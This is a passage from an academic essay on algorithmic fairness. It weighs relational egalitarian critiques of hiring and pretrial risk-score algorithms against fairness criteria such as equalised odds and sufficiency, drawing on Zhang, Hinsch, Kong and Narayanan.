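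Making it easier for everybody to leave wouldn't help much in Kamp and Fish's market. Raising $\tau$ from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the largest share that firms can keep only from 0.93 to 0.92, because firms can also leave more easily. The badly paid group's problem is that each firm expects every other firm to pay its members badly. One candidate can't change this expectation by refusing an offer, but an agreement that covers the whole market could change it for everyone at once. Because an equal split is also an equilibrium, the new expectation could outlast the agreement.

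Workers can also bargain over the software that manages them. In Spain, the delivery company Just Eat signed an agreement with two unions in 2021 that entitles workers' representatives to information about the algorithms that organise their work. This information is useful mainly to people who can act on it. In *Beyond Distributions*, Wegner, Decker and Leicht-Scholten quote Zajko, who thinks new AI systems might help shift power, but only if the people they are meant to help take part in designing them.

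Giving workers seats on a company's board does not necessarily raise their pay. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared German companies that had to give workers a third of the seats on their supervisory boards with slightly younger companies that were exempt because they were founded after August 1994. The study found no effect on wages or on workers' share of the firm's income. Shareholders can outvote a third of a board, so this is weak evidence against equal representation. A relational egalitarian might also value the seats even if they don't raise pay, because they oblige managers to answer workers' questions.

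### Explanations and appeals

An explanation would help Fish and Stark's candidate only if the firm knew something that the candidate didn't. If the firm knew about the better wage, it would have to admit that it was relying on the candidate's ignorance. But if it shared the candidate's false belief, it could honestly say that it offered 0.5 because nobody else would pay more, which would strengthen that belief.

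In Kamp and Fish's market, a firm could truthfully tell a badly paid candidate that every other firm would treat them the same way. If the candidate appealed, the firm would give the same answer. An outside arbitrator with the power to set wages could do more, but would need a standard for a fair wage, which again raises the problem of choosing a floor.

Appeals are more useful when a system gets its facts wrong, as with false accusations of welfare fraud. Narayanan distinguishes protections like appeals, which apply to individual decisions, from bias audits and impact assessments, which mostly concern a system's design. Campaigners have found it much easier to get statistical disparities fixed than to win a meaningful right of appeal. Appeals need staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. Narayanan has repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors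 come to light, point to small print requiring a person to always make the final decision.

The person who hears an appeal may not be fairer than the software. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for defendants, white defendants benefited more than black ones, because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient about bail than judges in racially mixed cities did. In another study that Narayanan cites, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overruled it. But judges often overrule risk scores for moral reasons that the designers left out, such as a defendant's youth.

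From a relational point of view, there is a reason for a right of appeal besides accuracy. Anderson thinks equals owe one another a justification for what they do, and someone who has to hear an objection can't simply disregard the person who makes it. This reason holds even if most appeals fail, although it is much weaker if they all fail.

### Guaranteeing basic capabilities

The most direct attempt to build Anderson's ideal into an algorithm comes from Zhang's 2022 conference paper *Affirmative Algorithms*, which considers the risk scores that American judges use to decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Zhang proposes lowering the scores of black defendants slightly, so that courts release more of them. Zhang would do this even if the arrest data were perfect, so correcting biased data is not the only aim.

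The argument starts from Anderson's claim that people need certain basic capabilities to relate as equals in their roles as human beings, participants in the economy and citizens. Detention damages these capabilities in all three roles. Detainees face assault and disease, may lose their jobs, and often can't get a ballot even though they are entitled to vote. They also plead guilty almost three times faster than defendants who are free, and a conviction makes it harder to find work later.

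Where many people are already in jail, detaining one more also harms people outside jail by separating children from their parents and breaking up the networks through which neighbours find jobs. Zhang calls this compounding injustice. A score that led courts to wrongly detain 20% of harmless defendants in every group would satisfy part of equalised odds, but it would do more damage in black neighbourhoods, which tend to have higher incarceration rates.

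One objection is that some of the extra people courts release will commit crimes, often against their neighbours. Zhang replies that detention may itself lead to later crime, and that most offences before trial are minor. One study followed defendants for two years and found that those held for at least three days were more likely to be rearrested than those released sooner, after adjusting for initial risk. In Washington, D.C., only 1% of released defendants committed a violent offence. Zhang accepts that the proposal would undermine its own aim if crime rose enough to make people unsafe, since safety is also a basic capability, and leaves the exact balance to local democratic decisions.

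In a study Narayanan describes, Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure this balance by asking people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that no existing risk score can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining them. If they are right, courts should release more defendants of every race. Zhang, who suggested that abolishing pretrial detention may be fairest, would probably welcome this.

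Zhang's proposal is an ethical argument, and Kasy and Abebe's estimate for Broward County comes closest to testing it. In that estimate, lowering black defendants' scores and raising white defendants' scores roughly halved the racial gap in average jail time, but most of the reduction came from detaining white defendants longer, which Zhang doesn't propose. Kasy and Abebe's figures imply that if only black defendants' scores had changed, the gap would have fallen from 23.5 days to 19.6.

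The proposal also does not fully match Zhang's argument for it, which concerns neighbourhoods where many people are in jail, because the adjustment depends on the defendant's race. It would help a black defendant from a suburb with little crime but not a white defendant from a heavily policed district. Adjusting for neighbourhood would fit the argument better and might be easier to defend in court. Zhang notes that it is unclear whether the law requires these scores to ignore race, and the Supreme Court has since barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions.

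Anderson's account of capabilities suggests a different remedy for hiring, ensuring that people can live decently without any particular job. If public support gave candidates without work a payoff just above zero instead of −1, nobody in Fish and Stark's game would accept a wage of 1 or less. If it made leaving worth at least 0.3 in Kamp and Fish's market, nobody would accept less than 0.3. The support would work like a wage floor but also reach people outside paid work, such as the carers Anderson thinks luck egalitarians neglect.

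No decision rule can supply this support by itself. Zhang's example is an algorithm that decides which homeless people in Los Angeles County get housing. A lottery would give everyone the same chance, but many would stay on the street because the county doesn't have enough homes. Public support also doesn't stop employers from ordering workers about and treating them with contempt, although workers who have it can better afford to leave.

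### Fairness criteria as diagnostics

Defenders of the fairness criteria can agree with most of this and still think the criteria worth having. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan regard them as "at best diagnostics" that can alert people to discrimination in a whole system of decisions, not as constraints to satisfy. According to Kong, they favour a middle view of equal opportunity, on which decision-makers should allow for differences in qualifications that result from past injustice. On this view, unequal error rates roughly measure the extra burden society places on a group.

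Amazon's choice of areas for free same-day delivery in 2016 shows the use and limits of a diagnostic. Journalists found that the share of white residents whose homes qualified was over double the share among black residents. Amazon said it had considered only cost and efficiency. The comparison revealed a problem that could have arisen without anyone at the company intending it, but it couldn't settle how much one retailer should do to make up for a long history of segregation. Narayanan thinks that question should be decided through democratic politics.

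A relational egalitarian can accept all of this and still worry that people will treat a passed test as proof that no harm exists. The firm that offers everyone 0.5, for example, satisfies every criterion. Requiring auditors to state which harms their tests can't detect would help.

Using fairness criteria only as diagnostics may also achieve too little. In Coate and Loury's market, equalised odds could permanently close a skill gap, provided that firms had to obey it, the test worked equally well for both groups and the trusted group was large enough. Measuring the gap without enforcing the criterion would not have closed it. Whether a criterion should be a constraint seems to depend on the market, so a general rule against constraints gives up some benefits.

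### Procedural fairness and social justice as separate tasks

Hinsch (2026) offers a more ambitious defence in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, which separates the fairness of a procedure from the justice of its results. He considers a procedure fair if it has a legitimate purpose, its predictions are reasonably accurate, and they are equally reliable in every group. This last condition is essentially sufficiency. Whether the results are just depends on whether the burdens on individuals are in proportion to what society gains and whether those burdens fit into a just overall distribution.

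On this view, a firm that offers everyone 0.5 may use a fair procedure and still pay an unjust wage, since Hinsch thinks market incomes can be too low to pay for the necessities of life. A minimum wage or redistribution would address that problem. A test of predictions shouldn't be expected to, so the firm's offer doesn't expose a flaw in the fairness criteria.

Hinsch prefers sufficiency to equalised odds because employers don't know which applicants are qualified. Hinsch therefore thinks a rate calculated only among qualified people is the wrong measure of anyone's risk. Employers do know whom the software rejected, and can ask how many of those rejections are likely to be mistakes. In the two-group example where equalised odds held, 20% of those refused in group a were qualified, compared with 6% in group b, which was unfair to group a by Hinsch's standard.

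The alternative that satisfied sufficiency gave qualified applicants in group a a 96% chance of an offer, and those in group b a 60% chance. Hinsch would call this procedurally fair and treat the shortage of offers in group b as a matter for distributive justice. He thinks settling on one criterion also prevents "fairness shopping", in which developers choose whichever measure suits their business.

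One of Hinsch's examples suggests a relational reply. An airline passenger knows that he isn't carrying a bomb, but the security staff don't. For him, the relevant risk is the chance that the system flags an innocent person, while for the staff it is the chance that a flagged person is innocent. Hinsch sides with the staff, because people can't always be expected to act on what others know about themselves. But if equals must justify their actions to each other by principles that both could accept, the risk to the passenger must also be justified. An innocent man from a group that the system flags twice as often has a complaint about the procedure, even if its alarms are equally reliable for every group.

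The two tasks are also harder to separate than Hinsch suggests, because a procedure can create the differences that it later measures. In Coate and Loury's market, firms' distrust keeps a group unskilled. Hinsch recognises something similar when he says that discrimination is wrong because of its cumulative effects. A woman whom one employer unfairly rejects can look elsewhere, but not if nearly every employer does the same. Fish and Stark make a similar point about a candidate whom the whole market expects to do badly.

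Kong instead uses distributive equality to explain what is wrong when a system denies people jobs or money, and relational equality to explain what is wrong when it stereotypes or erases them. Drawing on the philosopher Nancy Fraser, Kong argues that neither kind of wrong reduces to the other, since better pay doesn't automatically bring respect, or vice versa. Kong defends using two theories rather than a simpler single one on the grounds that people who rely on a single principle tend to neglect whatever they treat as secondary, as Marxists often did with sexism and racism.

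This division seems better than Hinsch's for handling insults and stereotypes, which concern neither the reliability of predictions nor the distribution of income. But Fish and Stark's low wage doesn't fit neatly on either side, because the candidate loses money as a result of how the firm and the candidate see each other.

### Can anyone audit relational equality?

An employer needs to know what a rule requires in order to comply with it. An auditor can calculate equalised odds from a spreadsheet, but there is no agreed test for whether a firm treats applicants as equals. Relational egalitarians largely admit this. Fish and Stark say they haven't completed a formal model of relational equality. Wegner and colleagues, who are reviewing research on relational justice and algorithms, expect that drawing concrete guidance from it will be difficult, and think researchers first need a clear account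 of the problems.

The objection is fair, but the usual criteria are less precise than they look. The similarity measures, causal models and true labels they rely on can be as open to dispute as a judgment about respect. Zhang adds that records of reoffending usually count arrests, so biased policing affects any measure of accuracy based on them.

Narayanan offers another reply, based on a 1959 essay by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Lindblom argued that officials can rarely rank their values in the abstract. They find out how much they care about freedom or security by choosing between actual policies that offer different amounts of each. If he was right, it is unrealistic to demand a complete definition of relational equality before anyone acts on it. A works council that compares two pay formulas may reach a sensible decision without such a definition. But software needs explicit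 goals in advance, so somebody still has to turn the council's decision into a rule.

Turning relational equality into a number is also risky, as Kong's criticism of balanced outputs suggests. An image generator could meet a target for equal proportions by drawing as many white criminals as black ones, without portraying anyone more respectfully.

Some parts of relational equality are easier to check. An auditor can compare a firm's wages with what its rivals pay, count how many appeals succeed, and test whether applicants without work can afford to refuse an offer. The auditor can also find some evidence of power the firm has not used by checking its contracts and union agreements to see whether it may cut pay or abolish appeals without anyone else's consent.
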